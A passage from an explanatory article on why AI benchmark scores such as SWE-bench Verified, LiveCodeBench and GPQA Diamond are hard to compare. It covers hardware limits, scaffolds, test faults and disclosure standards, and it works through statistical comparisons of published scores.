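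Anthropic attributes the higher scores under generous resource limits to methods that work only with those resources. On the Bayesian network task, some models start by installing large Python data-science packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before the model starts writing its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs much less memory. A tight limit therefore favours models that happen to choose the method that needs less memory, while a generous limit also rewards models that use large packages well.

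Anthropic found an effect in the same direction with its other models, though the size varied. It hasn't rigorously tested other developers' models. Anthropic also varied the memory available for 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each. Scores were only 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory than with the baseline. SWE-bench tasks need less memory, so a smaller effect makes sense.

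Anthropic recommends that benchmark maintainers specify guaranteed and maximum resources separately, and set them close enough together that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it considers three times the recommended resources a reasonable maximum. It also advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 percentage points until the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations.

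The 3-point threshold is not especially cautious. Suppose two models each attempt the same 500 problems once, 10% of the problems are solved by only one model, and one model leads by 3 points. The standard error of the difference is 1.4 points, so a lead of up to 2.8 points could easily be due to chance, even on identical machines. A hardware difference would add to that uncertainty.

### One scaffold for all, or each developer's best

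Evaluators who want to compare models usually give them all the same simple scaffold. Vals AI uses mini-SWE-agent for this reason, and SWE-bench's maintainers avoid tuning their scaffold for higher scores. The best argument for a shared scaffold is that it keeps differences in scaffold engineering out of the comparison. If each developer can adjust the tools and prompts until its own model scores well, a model may lead because its developer spent more time on the benchmark. Epoch AI warns about this kind of tuning. A simple public scaffold is also easier for others to rerun.

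However, a shared scaffold can favour some models, as a shared terminal can on contest problems. Brand and Denain point out that developers optimize their models for some scaffolds more than others. DeepSeek-R1-0528's score of 33% underestimates what the model can do if it scores 57.6% with another scaffold.

This is the best argument for using each developer's preferred scaffold. That argument matters most when someone wants to know the upper limit of a model's abilities, for instance to decide whether it is safe to release. But the Vals AI results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 show that an evaluator can't assume the developer's own product will give the highest score.

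The choice can reverse a ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70.2% with its custom scaffold and 62.3% without it. OpenAI's o3 scored 69.1% without a custom scaffold for that model, so it trails Claude by 1.1 points in one comparison and leads by 6.8 in the other. (Anthropic also used 489 problems for Claude, so the comparison is slightly uneven.)

Using the same scaffold for every model is the better default for ranking them, provided the evaluator checks the logs for failed tool calls. To estimate maximum ability, the evaluator should try several scaffolds and report the best result and the number tried. Epoch AI now does some of both. It uses its own simple loop unless it states otherwise, and also publishes results from Claude Code and Codex.

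### The current standing of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended that other developers do the same, citing faulty tests and contamination.

OpenAI audited 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a working fix with a different function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

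The 82 problems are 16.4% of the full benchmark. In June 2025, Brand and Denain had estimated an error rate of 5% to 10% after examining 40 problems that none of five leading systems could solve. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. All three reproduced the human fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. In one case, GPT-5.2's reasoning included a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description left out, along with roughly which version of Django had introduced it.

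Newer results make high scores harder to trust. Claude Opus 5 tops the Vals AI ranking with 97.0%, which means it failed 15 problems. It must therefore have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considered faulty and described as extremely difficult or impossible to solve. The model may have memorized the fixes, it may be better at guessing what the tests require, or OpenAI may have judged some problems too harshly.

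Projects may also reject patches that pass the tests. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, paid four maintainers from three of the projects to review patches that had passed, and the maintainers would not merge many of them.

Vals AI has stopped running SWE-bench Verified on new models because scores have saturated. In the Hacker News discussion *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, SWE-bench co-creator Ofir Press agreed that the benchmark was saturated, with a top score of 93.9%, but said that models below that level still had room to improve. It may still be useful for weaker models, though contamination affects their scores too.

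OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. This harder benchmark from Scale AI has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). CAIS tests all models on it with the same setup. But in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, so changing benchmarks hasn't eliminated faulty tests.

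## Publishing a score that others can compare

Readers can allow for differences in setup only if evaluators report them. LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) cites these scores as a case where two evaluators used different harnesses. Without the harness names, the scores look like they came from two different models.

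### What laboratories disclose

Developers report their settings in table rows, footnotes, chart shading or separate documents. In a 2025 table for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind used separate rows for single and multiple attempts on GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench v5. xAI had left unclear whether Grok 3's 79.4% on LiveCodeBench came from one attempt or several. Google's table lists that score under multiple attempts and gives 70.6% for a single attempt. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75.6% with one attempt, which is 5.0 points above Grok 3's single-attempt score but 3.8 points below xAI's headline figure.

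Google now publishes a method document with each major model. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* for Gemini 3.5 Flash names the API and the exact model identifier. Scores are pass@1 with default sampling settings unless noted otherwise, and "single attempt" rules out majority voting. Google averages several trials on "smaller benchmarks" but doesn't say how many trials or which benchmarks. It was more specific about Gemini 3 on SWE-bench Verified, where it averaged ten trials and gave the model a shell, a file tool and a tool for submitting its answer.

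Listing sampling settings in a model card can spare outside evaluators from guessing them. DeepSeek's model card for R1, for example, lists a temperature of 0.6 and a top_p of 0.95. AISBench, an evaluation tool, quotes these settings in its instructions for reproducing published scores, together with a 32,768-token output limit.

Other developers carefully disclose some details of their evaluation setup but leave out others. OpenAI's gpt-oss model card separates scores by tool access and reasoning effort, and OpenAI listed the 23 SWE-bench problems that it couldn't run. But many of its published results don't include the number of trials. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives a date window, a token limit and the change to the LiveCodeBench prompt, but not the number of problems in the window.

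A developer's own scores may not form a consistent series either. Anthropic has changed its SWE-bench Verified setup several times:

| Model | Anthropic's setup |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 problems; shell, file editor and planning tool |
| Claude 4 models | all 500 problems; no planning tool; reasoning off |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | apparently the same, averaged over 5 trials |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | reasoning on, averaged over 25 trials |
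| Claude Opus 4.7 | maximum reasoning effort, averaged over 5 trials |

Going from 5 trials to 25 only makes the average more stable, while turning reasoning on can raise the score. A comparison of Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 therefore mixes a change of model with a change of setting. OpenAI also changed settings between models on AIME. It used a majority vote among 64 answers for o1 and among 8 for o3, and by GPT-5 it seems to have dropped voting and added tools.

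### Copied scores and reruns

Developers usually copy the scores of rival models they include in their tables. Unless it notes otherwise, Google uses the results that other companies report for their own models. For the Gemini 3 Deep Think comparison, Google DeepMind used results for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 at the maximum reasoning setting where available, and otherwise the best reasoning result it could find. xAI followed a similar rule for Grok 4.6.

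When a developer copies its rivals' scores into a table, each score reflects the setup that rival used. Rerunning all the models would remove many of these differences, but the developer would then control how its competitors are tested, and it would know the best settings for its own model much better than for theirs.

A table with copied scores is not a controlled experiment, though it is easy to read as one. If the developer marks which scores it copied and which it measured, readers at least know where to look for the missing settings.

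### How independent evaluators work

Independent evaluators can test models from many developers with the same code. Grading is the most important thing to hold constant. Standardizing how models generate answers is more complicated, because a setting that suits one model may worsen another's performance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to grade every model the same way, and to decide how strictly to standardize prompts and settings according to the purpose of the test.

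The table compares three sources of LiveCodeBench scores with Epoch AI's method for GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI doesn't run LiveCodeBench itself.

| Evaluator | Problems and window | Attempts | Tools and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals AI | LiveCodeBench v6, over 1,000 problems from May 2023 to 2025 | one run | example tests in the prompt; hidden tests only for grading |
| Artificial Analysis | LiveCodeBench, release and window not stated | pass@1, number of repeats not stated | one prompt and one extracted program |
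| Jain and colleagues | LiveCodeBench; main comparison from September 2023 to May 2024 | ten per problem, averaged | examples in the prompt; no execution before grading |
| Epoch AI | GPQA Diamond, 198 questions | 16 runs for most models | none |

The error bars on Vals AI's AIME and LiveCodeBench pages have the same label but cover different kinds of uncertainty. Vals AI runs LiveCodeBench only once, and it calculates error bars for single-run benchmarks from the spread of scores across problems. It warns that these error bars don't cover changes in prompt, random seed or deployment. It repeats only a few benchmarks, such as the AIME, and calculates their standard error from the differences between runs.

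Vals AI also publishes settings for each model. Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.5 (Thinking)* (2025) lists a temperature of 1 and a limit of 64,000 output tokens. For Grok 4.5, Vals AI (2026) used a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 500,000. It ran both models on the same benchmark at high reasoning effort.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets a default temperature of 0 and a limit of 16,384 output tokens for non-reasoning models. For reasoning models, the defaults are a temperature of 0.6 and the largest output the developer allows. A developer's recommended temperature overrides either default. Artificial Analysis retries failed requests up to 30 times, reviews any that still fail, and withholds results affected by persistent failures. This is much safer than counting every failed request as a wrong answer.

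For LiveCodeBench, Artificial Analysis used the official problem prompt but left out the system prompts, the general instructions that come before the problem. Its method page gives more detail on AIME 2025, for which Artificial Analysis made ten attempts per question and used a language model as a backup to the automatic grader.

Epoch AI uses each API's default temperature and an empty system prompt. For most of its own benchmarks, readers can open logs with every model response, its score and its token count. A CAPTCHA blocks bots to reduce the risk that the answers end up in training data. Readers can use the logs to find causes of a low score other than a lack of knowledge. For example, Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The model had often ignored the required answer format, and Epoch AI gave no credit for those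 replies.

Independent scores can still disagree. On Artificial Analysis' *LiveCodeBench Benchmark Leaderboard*, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scores 91.7% and Gemini 3 Flash Preview scores 90.8%. Vals AI gives the same models 86.4% and 85.6%. The gaps of 5.3 and 5.2 points are several times the standard error of about one point. Because they are nearly equal and in the same direction, they suggest a difference in the problems, prompt or grader more than chance variation in one run. Artificial Analysis doesn't state which LiveCodeBench release or date window it used, so it's hard to tell which of these differs.

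### LiveCodeBench reaches its ceiling

Vals AI's final LiveCodeBench ranking has 143 entries. These are some of the results from September 1, 2026, with the price of each model's output:

| Rank | Model | Score | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.52% | $50 |
| 2 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.78% | $50 |
| 3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.48% | $3.75 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5 | 89.03% | $25 |
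| 10 | Qwen 3.8 Max | 87.85% | $6 |
| 21 | GPT-5 Mini | 86.61% | $2 |
| 51 | gpt-oss-120b | 83.23% | $0.60 |

If each score has an independent standard error of about one point, two models need to differ by roughly 2.7 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. The first and tenth models differ by 2.67. Testing them on the same problems makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the order of neighbouring models still means very little. Vals AI has archived the benchmark for this reason and no longer runs it on new models. Artificial Analysis removed it from its main index in January 2026 and has since stopped actively reporting it.

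The benchmark still has some value. Vals AI reports that models are nearly perfect on the easy problems but struggle with the hard ones. Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.6 Terra by 3.9 points on the full set and by 9.6 points on the 100 newest hard problems that Gao and colleagues used, even after they corrected the grader. An evaluator who wants to separate strong models could use only hard problems, although contamination would still be a concern.

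The apparent ceiling of about 90% may also come partly from Vals AI's setup. Gemini 3 Pro's 91.7% at Artificial Analysis is higher than any score on Vals AI's list, including those of models released many months later. GLM 5.2's 69.5% also looks odd, since GLM 5.1 has 81.4% and GLM 5.3 has 80.5%. A problem with the provider, token limit or answer extraction seems at least as likely as an unusually weak release. Grok 3 Mini Reasoning appears twice, with 76.2% and 66.3%. The higher-scoring entry used over three times as many tokens per problem, so the two entries are probably different effort levels.

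### Are self-reported scores inflated?

Epoch AI compared developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond with scores from its own runs. For each developer, it used the best model it had tested on GPQA.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
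| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Mistral hadn't published a GPQA score, so Epoch AI used a third party's result that Mistral had endorsed. Across the other seven models, the developers' scores are on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's. Six of the seven are higher, but a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight if each difference were equally likely to go either way.

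This is decent evidence against the general claim that developers inflate their scores. If they routinely picked their best run, or reported a majority vote as a single attempt, the gaps should be larger and more consistent. Epoch AI looked for signs of undisclosed majority voting and found none.

The test couldn't detect small amounts of inflation, though. With these standard errors, a single model's score would have to be about 4 to 6 points too high before the difference became significant. The standard errors include uncertainty from the choice of questions, but Epoch AI and the developer used the same 198 questions, so much of that uncertainty should cancel. A test based on the variation between runs could therefore detect smaller gaps. That test would also have to allow for chance in the developer's own result, which Epoch AI treats as a fixed number.

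Different evaluators' scores also agree more easily on GPQA Diamond than on many other benchmarks, because everyone uses the same questions, the model picks one of four answers, and the test needs no code execution or scaffold. LiveCodeBench evaluators must also choose a release, a date window and a grader, and SWE-bench scores also depend on the tools and machines used. OpenAI's score for GPT-5 is 1.2 points higher than Epoch AI's on GPQA Diamond, but 5.9 points higher than Vals AI's on SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI used fewer problems and a higher effort setting.

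Even GPQA scores can differ between evaluators. Anthropic published 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs, with an uncertainty of 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different evaluation settings but can't identify which ones, because evaluators often don't report their prompt and temperature. This model isn't in the eight-model comparison, which includes only one model from each developer.

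Similar scores can come from different setups. Vals AI reported 70.6% for Qwen3-235B on LiveCodeBench, and Qwen reported 70.7%. But Vals AI used problems from as early as May 2023, while Qwen used only those from October 2024 to February 2025.

### Shared evaluation software

Evaluators can avoid some accidental differences by using the same public harness. EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness and Hugging Face's lighteval cover many standard benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect also supports agents and detailed logs, and Epoch AI uses it for its own tests. EvalScope has a ready-made LiveCodeBench task.

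A published score needs more than the name of the harness, because users can change its settings or accept defaults without noticing them. EvalScope's example command for LiveCodeBench runs just 10 problems, with a comment to remove this limit for a formal evaluation. Someone who misses the comment will get a score based on less than 1% of the benchmark.

Evaluation software can't correct for differences in how providers serve a model. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* includes Epoch AI's results for GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond across 15 providers. The model scored around 80% through some and below 40% through others. An evaluator who reports the harness, prompt and temperature but not the provider could leave out the biggest source of error.

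Batzner and colleagues tested how well public results can be reproduced when the software is known. They reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, Stanford's evaluation framework, and compared the individual answers with the official records. On one benchmark, the same instructions selected different examples because the data's row order had changed. On another, the official records for a Pythia model contained empty answers with scores of zero, while the new run produced text. Average scores alone wouldn't have revealed the cause of either difference.

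### NIST's guidance and the International Network

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of its benchmark guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guidance as voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff who test AI systems. The draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run tests, and analyze and report results. NIST took comments until March 31.

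In July 2026, the International Network, whose members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, built on the draft with advice for outside evaluators. It recommends that they keep full logs and record the model version, provider, code revision, prompt templates, generation settings and grading configuration. It also recommends that they report uncertainty and number each version of an evaluation. If a small trial run gives results far from the developer's published score, the Network advises evaluators to investigate before paying for the full test.

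An evaluator who tries ten prompts on a benchmark and reports the best score has partly fitted the prompt to those problems. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests tuning on 70% to 80% of the items and computing the final score on the remaining 20% to 30%. This works poorly for small benchmarks such as the AIME, where only six to nine problems would remain for the final score. On LiveCodeBench's release_v6, a 20% share is 211 problems, which raises the standard error for a model that solves 80% from 1.2 points to 2.8. The Network acknowledges that the absolute number of items matters more than the percentages. For the AIME, tuning on an earlier year's problems would be more practical.

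Neither document requires developers to publish anything. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more direct requirements for some safety evaluations. According to the Network, it requires evaluations to be reproducible, with evidence that their results are valid both within the test and outside it. These requirements don't amount to a rule that developers must state the token limit for every coding score in a launch announcement.

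### A shared format for results

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, has a format called Every Eval Ever that stores a result in a file software can read. Batzner and colleagues describe fields for the source of the result, the model, the generation settings and the meaning of the metric. A record also shows whether the developer or someone else ran the test. An optional second file holds the individual prompts, answers and scores.

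The Coalition provides converters for HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect, so evaluators who use those tools don't have to fill in the format by hand. By May 2026, the shared database had more than 200,000 results covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how contributors can also show a score on a model's Hugging Face page, with a link to the full record. A proposal in the Drupal project, which develops website-building software, would use the format for the project's own AI evaluations.

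The format requires only a few fields, because a strict version would exclude most existing results. A valid record can therefore still lack the settings that a reader needs. Batzner and colleagues calculated how often each field was filled in, giving equal weight to each of 31 reporting formats:

| Field | Filled in |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Source of the benchmark | 96% |
| Name of the metric | 77% |
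| Number of samples for the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Platform that served the model | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Token limit | 23% |

If every result counts equally instead, the platform is missing or unknown in 98% of cases. Evaluators nearly always name the model and the benchmark but usually leave out how they ran the evaluation. The database isn't a random sample of published scores, but this pattern is hard to dismiss.

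Records in the database are permanent. If two evaluators get different scores for the same model, both scores stay. Contributors handle mistakes through separate corrections or retractions. Keeping every record makes disagreements easier to find, but if nobody wrote down the temperature used in an evaluation, the database can't recover it.

### An outside auditor with two runs

A 2026 proposal goes beyond better documentation and calls for outside audits. Developers would choose the benchmarks and give an auditor access to the model at least a week before release. The auditor would run a standard setup and, if the developer wanted, a second setup with the developer's own tools or scaffold. It would publish the scores at launch.

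Readers could use the standard run to rank models and the configured run to judge a model's maximum ability. The gap between the two would show how much the configuration changes the score. Vals AI already has something like this pair of runs in its SWE-bench results for GPT-5.5, which it tested in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenAI's Codex.

Computing costs would be manageable for many benchmarks. At the costs Vals AI recorded for GPT-5.5, one pass through all 500 SWE-bench problems with both scaffolds would cost roughly $1,000, and five passes about $5,000. Running Claude Fable 5.1 on 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems would cost less, about $300 at Vals AI's token counts.

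The larger obstacles are staff, time and access. An auditor would need specialists for different subjects and enough engineers to debug two setups in a week. Developers often finish evaluations shortly before launch, so an infrastructure failure could force them to choose between delaying the launch and accepting an incomplete audit. Developers would also have to trust an outside group with an unreleased model. The auditor would need some way to check that the tested model was close to the one customers received, which is also difficult.

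Funding could compromise the auditor's independence. The proposal favours nonprofits funded by companies, governments and donors, with no dominant funder and no company representatives on their boards. Its example is Euro NCAP, which has published standardized crash-test ratings for cars since 1997. Carmakers take part voluntarily because good ratings help them sell cars. AI developers may have less reason to join while they can publish their own favourable comparisons, although large customers could demand audited scores before signing a contract.

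The proposal seems most useful for benchmarks where the scaffold or tools affect scores a lot. For GPQA Diamond, where Epoch AI's ordinary reruns agree with most published scores, a second configured run would probably add little. An auditor would also need to limit how long developers can tune their setup on the test problems, or the second score might mostly reflect preparation for that benchmark.

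### A minimum disclosure list

A useful disclosure can fit in a short table. The right-hand column gives these details for Vals AI's LiveCodeBench score for Grok 4.5, using the settings on Vals AI's model and benchmark pages.

| What to state | Entry for Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Score and uncertainty | 87.35%, with a standard error of 0.96 points |
| Evaluator and date | Vals AI, July 2026 |
| Model and provider | Grok 4.5, served by SpaceXAI |
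| Problem set | LiveCodeBench v6, over 1,000 problems; exact number not stated |
| Date window | May 2023 to 2025 |
| Prompt | problem description and example tests; exact wording not stated |
| Reasoning and sampling | high effort, temperature 0.7, top_p 0.95, default top_k |
| Token limit | 500,000 output tokens |
| Tools and feedback | none described |
| Attempts and selection | one run, no selection described |
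| Grading | Python programs on hidden tests; time limit not stated |
| Averaging | not stated |
| Failed requests and refusals | not stated |
| Harness version and logs | not stated |

For a software-repository task, the list should also include the scaffold, the limit on steps or total tokens, network access, and the processor and memory limits. A developer that includes rivals' scores should say whether it copied each score or reran the evaluation.

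Vals AI does not state how it averaged its results, and the method can change the score. If it ran each of the 1,055 problems once and weighted them equally, 921 correct answers would give 87.30% and 922 would give 87.39%, but the reported score is 87.35%. The usual formula would also give a standard error of 1.02 points instead of the reported 0.96. Vals AI may have averaged the scores for easy, medium and hard problems with equal weight, which could explain both differences. In that case, someone who reran the same model on the same problems and counted the correct answers would get a different score.

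## Checking whether two published scores can be compared

Few published scores come with every detail on that list, so a reader usually has to compare two incomplete descriptions. The procedure below still works if the reader treats missing details as unknown rather than assuming they match.

1. Write down both setups side by side, with "not stated" wherever a detail is missing.
2. Mark each row as the same, different or unknown. A shared label isn't enough for "the same", since "LiveCodeBench v6" has meant at least four sets of problems.
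3. For each row that isn't the same, estimate which score the mismatch favours and by how much. The best basis is a measurement on a similar model and benchmark. Without one, the size stays unknown.
4. Compute the standard error of the difference, which covers chance but none of the mismatches.
5. Accept the comparison if the interval excludes zero and the remaining mismatches are too small to change the conclusion. If a mismatch has a clear effect, limit the claim to what the two setups have in common. If a mismatch could account for most of the difference or reverse the order, re-run at least one of the models.

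It helps to do the first three steps before looking at which model is ahead, because it's tempting to search harder for mismatches when you don't like the result. The estimates from step 3 are too rough to subtract from a score, and effects can overlap, as they did for o4-mini's Codeforces ratings. The estimates are mainly useful for judging whether a mismatch is large enough to matter.

### Two scores for DeepSeek-R1

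*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1 model scored 65.9% on LiveCodeBench, on problems from August 2024 to January 2025. Vals AI lists "DeepSeek R1" at 70.22%. The scores differ by 4.3 points, and most details of the two evaluation setups either differ or are unknown.

| Part of the setup | DeepSeek | Vals AI | Likely effect on Vals AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
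| Model version | original R1 | not stated | higher if it was the May 2025 version |
| Problems | August 2024 to January 2025 | over 1,000, from May 2023 to 2025 | higher |
| Prompt | asks for step-by-step reasoning | exact wording not stated | unknown |
| Attempts | eight per problem, averaged | one run | more noise, no clear direction |
| Sampling | temperature 0.6, top_p 0.95 | not stated for R1 | unknown |
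| Token limit | 32,768 | not stated for R1 | unknown |
| Averaging | apparently every problem equally | not stated | higher if by difficulty level |
| Provider | not stated | not stated for this run | unknown |

The most visible difference is in the date windows. DeepSeek doesn't give the number of problems in its window, but it can be estimated from the results by difficulty. R1 solved 100% of the easy problems, 83.45% of the medium ones and 34.44% of the hard ones. With eight attempts per problem, 83.45% fits 494 successes in 592 attempts, which would mean 74 medium problems. The same reasoning suggests 52 easy and 98 hard problems, for a total of 224. Weighting the three success rates by these numbers gives 65.85%, which matches the reported score.

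If those numbers are right, 44% of DeepSeek's problems were hard, compared with 24% in the 511-problem release_v2. With the same success rate at each difficulty level, R1 would solve about 78% of release_v2. If it also solved 65.9% of the 544 problems that later releases added, it would score 71.5% on all 1,055, so the choice of problems alone could explain the whole gap. The older problems may also have been in R1's training data, since DeepSeek gives July 2024 as the cutoff of the model that R1 was built on.

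The averaging method could also explain the gap. Giving the three difficulty levels equal weight raises DeepSeek's own result from 65.9% to 72.6% from the same answers. Vals AI hasn't said that it averages this way, but its errors for DeepSeek V3 and Grok 4.5 are smaller than the usual formula gives. Vals AI's *DeepSeek V3 (03/24/2025)* (2025) lists 65.48% ± 1.16 points on LiveCodeBench, while the formula gives 1.46 points for 1,055 problems. An error calculated within each difficulty level would be smaller because it leaves out the large differences between levels. The effects of the two explanations can't be added together, because equal weighting removes the effect of having more hard problems in one set.

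### Which R1 did Vals AI test?

DeepSeek released an updated R1, called R1-0528, in May 2025. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI hardware, lists the scores DeepSeek reported for it, including 73.3% on LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to May 2025. DeepSeek got that result with 16 attempts per problem and a 64,000-token limit, so it isn't strictly comparable with the original R1's 65.9%. Still, a reader who mistook one version for the other could easily get the score wrong by several points.

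Vals AI has published two LiveCodeBench scores under the name DeepSeek R1. Its older page, *DeepSeek R1*, gives 58.7% for a model released on January 20, 2025 and served by the provider Fireworks AI. This was almost certainly the original R1, because Fireworks AI offers the update under a separate name (Fireworks AI, *Deepseek R1 05/28*, 2025). The other score, 70.22%, comes from a ranking that gives no release date for R1. The ranking lists a different price, $5.40 per million output tokens instead of $8, but a provider can change its price without changing the model.

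The Vals AI score fits the original model somewhat better than R1-0528. A score of 70.22% on 1,055 problems means about 741 solved. If R1-0528 solved 73.3% of the 454 newest problems, or 333, it would have solved only 408 of the 601 older ones, or 68%. A model should do better on the older problems if they are easier. This reasoning assumes that Vals AI's setup is otherwise as favourable as DeepSeek's, and it may not be. Qwen3-235B scored about the same at Vals AI as in Qwen's own test on a later window, although the older problems in Vals AI's test should have raised its score. The version therefore remains unknown.

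For step 4, the standard error is at most 3.2 points for DeepSeek's score, if it is based on 224 problems, and about 1.4 for Vals AI's. Combining them gives 3.5, so the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −2.5 to 11.1 points. The scores are probably even less comparable than this interval indicates, because the calculation treats both sets of problems as random draws from the same pool, and the difficulty labels suggest that they aren't.

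Differences in the problems, the averaging and the model version could each produce a gap of 4.3 points or more, and a low token limit or an unreliable provider could have narrowed it. The two totals aren't enough to separate these effects. Vals AI's own change from 58.7% to 70.22% is also hard to interpret, because the older page doesn't state which LiveCodeBench release it used. The 70.22% therefore doesn't establish that DeepSeek understated its score or that R1 improved after its release.

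### NousCoder-14B and Qwen3-14B

Nous Research trained NousCoder-14B from Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning and reported scores of 67.87% for NousCoder-14B and 60.79% for Qwen3-14B. The evaluation setups match much better than they would if different groups had reported the scores.

| Part of the setup | NousCoder-14B | Qwen3-14B | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 454, August 2024 to May 2025 | the same 454 | yes |
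| Prompt | standard LiveCodeBench prompt | apparently the same | probably |
| Sampling | temperature 0.6, top_p 0.95 | apparently the same | probably |
| Attempts per problem | probably eight | probably eight | probably |
| Context length | 81,920 tokens | apparently 40,960 tokens | no |
| Choice of model version | best on the test problems | none | no |

Nous Research doesn't state how many attempts the model made at each problem in the test. One attempt per problem can't produce the published 67.87%, because 308 correct answers out of 454 make 67.84% and 309 make 68.06%. Eight attempts per problem could produce it, with 2,465 successes out of 3,632, and the training also used groups of eight answers. However, two scores for other versions of the model don't exactly match eight attempts, so the number isn't certain.

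The context length limits the prompt and the answer together. Nous Research's results table has a row for each length:

| Context length | Qwen3-14B | NousCoder-14B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,960 tokens | 60.79% | 63.35% | 2.56 points |
| 81,920 tokens | 60.79% | 67.87% | 7.08 points |

Qwen3-14B has the same score in both rows, and the same pass@8 of 75.11%. Two separate runs would be very unlikely to match to the second decimal on both measures, so Nous Research probably tested Qwen3-14B once and copied the result into the second row. The training curve starts with the untrained model at 40,960 tokens, so the single test was probably run at that length.

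The headline gain of 7.08 points therefore combines the effects of training and a longer context. The longer context added 4.5 points to NousCoder's score, but these results don't show how much it would have added to Qwen3-14B's. It might have added less, because Nous Research trained NousCoder without penalizing answers that ran past the limit, which may have taught the model to write longer answers.

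Selection may also have raised NousCoder's score. Nous Research saved versions of the model during training, tested them on LiveCodeBench and kept the best. It also tried three training methods, and the 67.87% comes from the best of them. The other two reached 66.26% and 66.52% at the longer context. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores favours versions that scored well on those 454 problems partly by chance.

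### The unpaired interval

When only the two totals are available, the standard error of the difference is

SE(difference) = sqrt(SE_A² + SE_B²),

and the 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 times that. With the usual formula for one score, the standard errors are 2.19 points for NousCoder and 2.29 for Qwen3-14B. Combined, they give

sqrt(2.19² + 2.29²) = 3.17 points.

The interval for the 7.08-point difference is therefore 7.08 ± 6.21, or about 0.9 to 13.3 points. It excludes zero, but only just.

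This interval is somewhat too wide because the formula for one score assumes a single attempt per problem. The pass@8 scores show how much narrower it could be. Qwen3-14B solved 75.11% of the problems at least once, and NousCoder solved 78.41%. The scores vary least across problems if each model has the same success rate on every problem it solved at least once. The standard error of the difference would then be 2.3 points, and the interval would run from 2.5 to 11.7. If there were eight attempts per problem, the correct unpaired interval lies somewhere between these two.

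At the matched context length, the difference is 2.56 points, and both the wider interval (−3.8 to 8.9) and the narrower one (−1.8 to 6.9) include zero. NousCoder at 81,920 tokens scored higher than Qwen3-14B at 40,960, and that difference is probably more than chance, setting aside the effect of selection. But the published totals don't establish that the training alone improved the model's score on this kind of problem.

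### The paired interval

The unpaired formula ignores the fact that both models attempted the same problems and tend to fail on the same hard ones. This shared variation cancels when the evaluator subtracts one model's result from the other's on each problem. Let d_i be the difference on problem i and d̄ the mean of all n differences. Miller gives the standard error of that mean, which can be written as

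SE(d̄) = sqrt( Σ(d_i − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ).

When there are several attempts per problem, the evaluator first averages their results, so each problem still contributes one difference. The earlier formula for pairs of single attempts, used for two models on 80 problems, is nearly the same calculation when every result is 0 or 1.

In this invented example, two models make four attempts at each of eight problems.

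| Problem | Model A | Model B | Difference | Squared distance from the mean difference |
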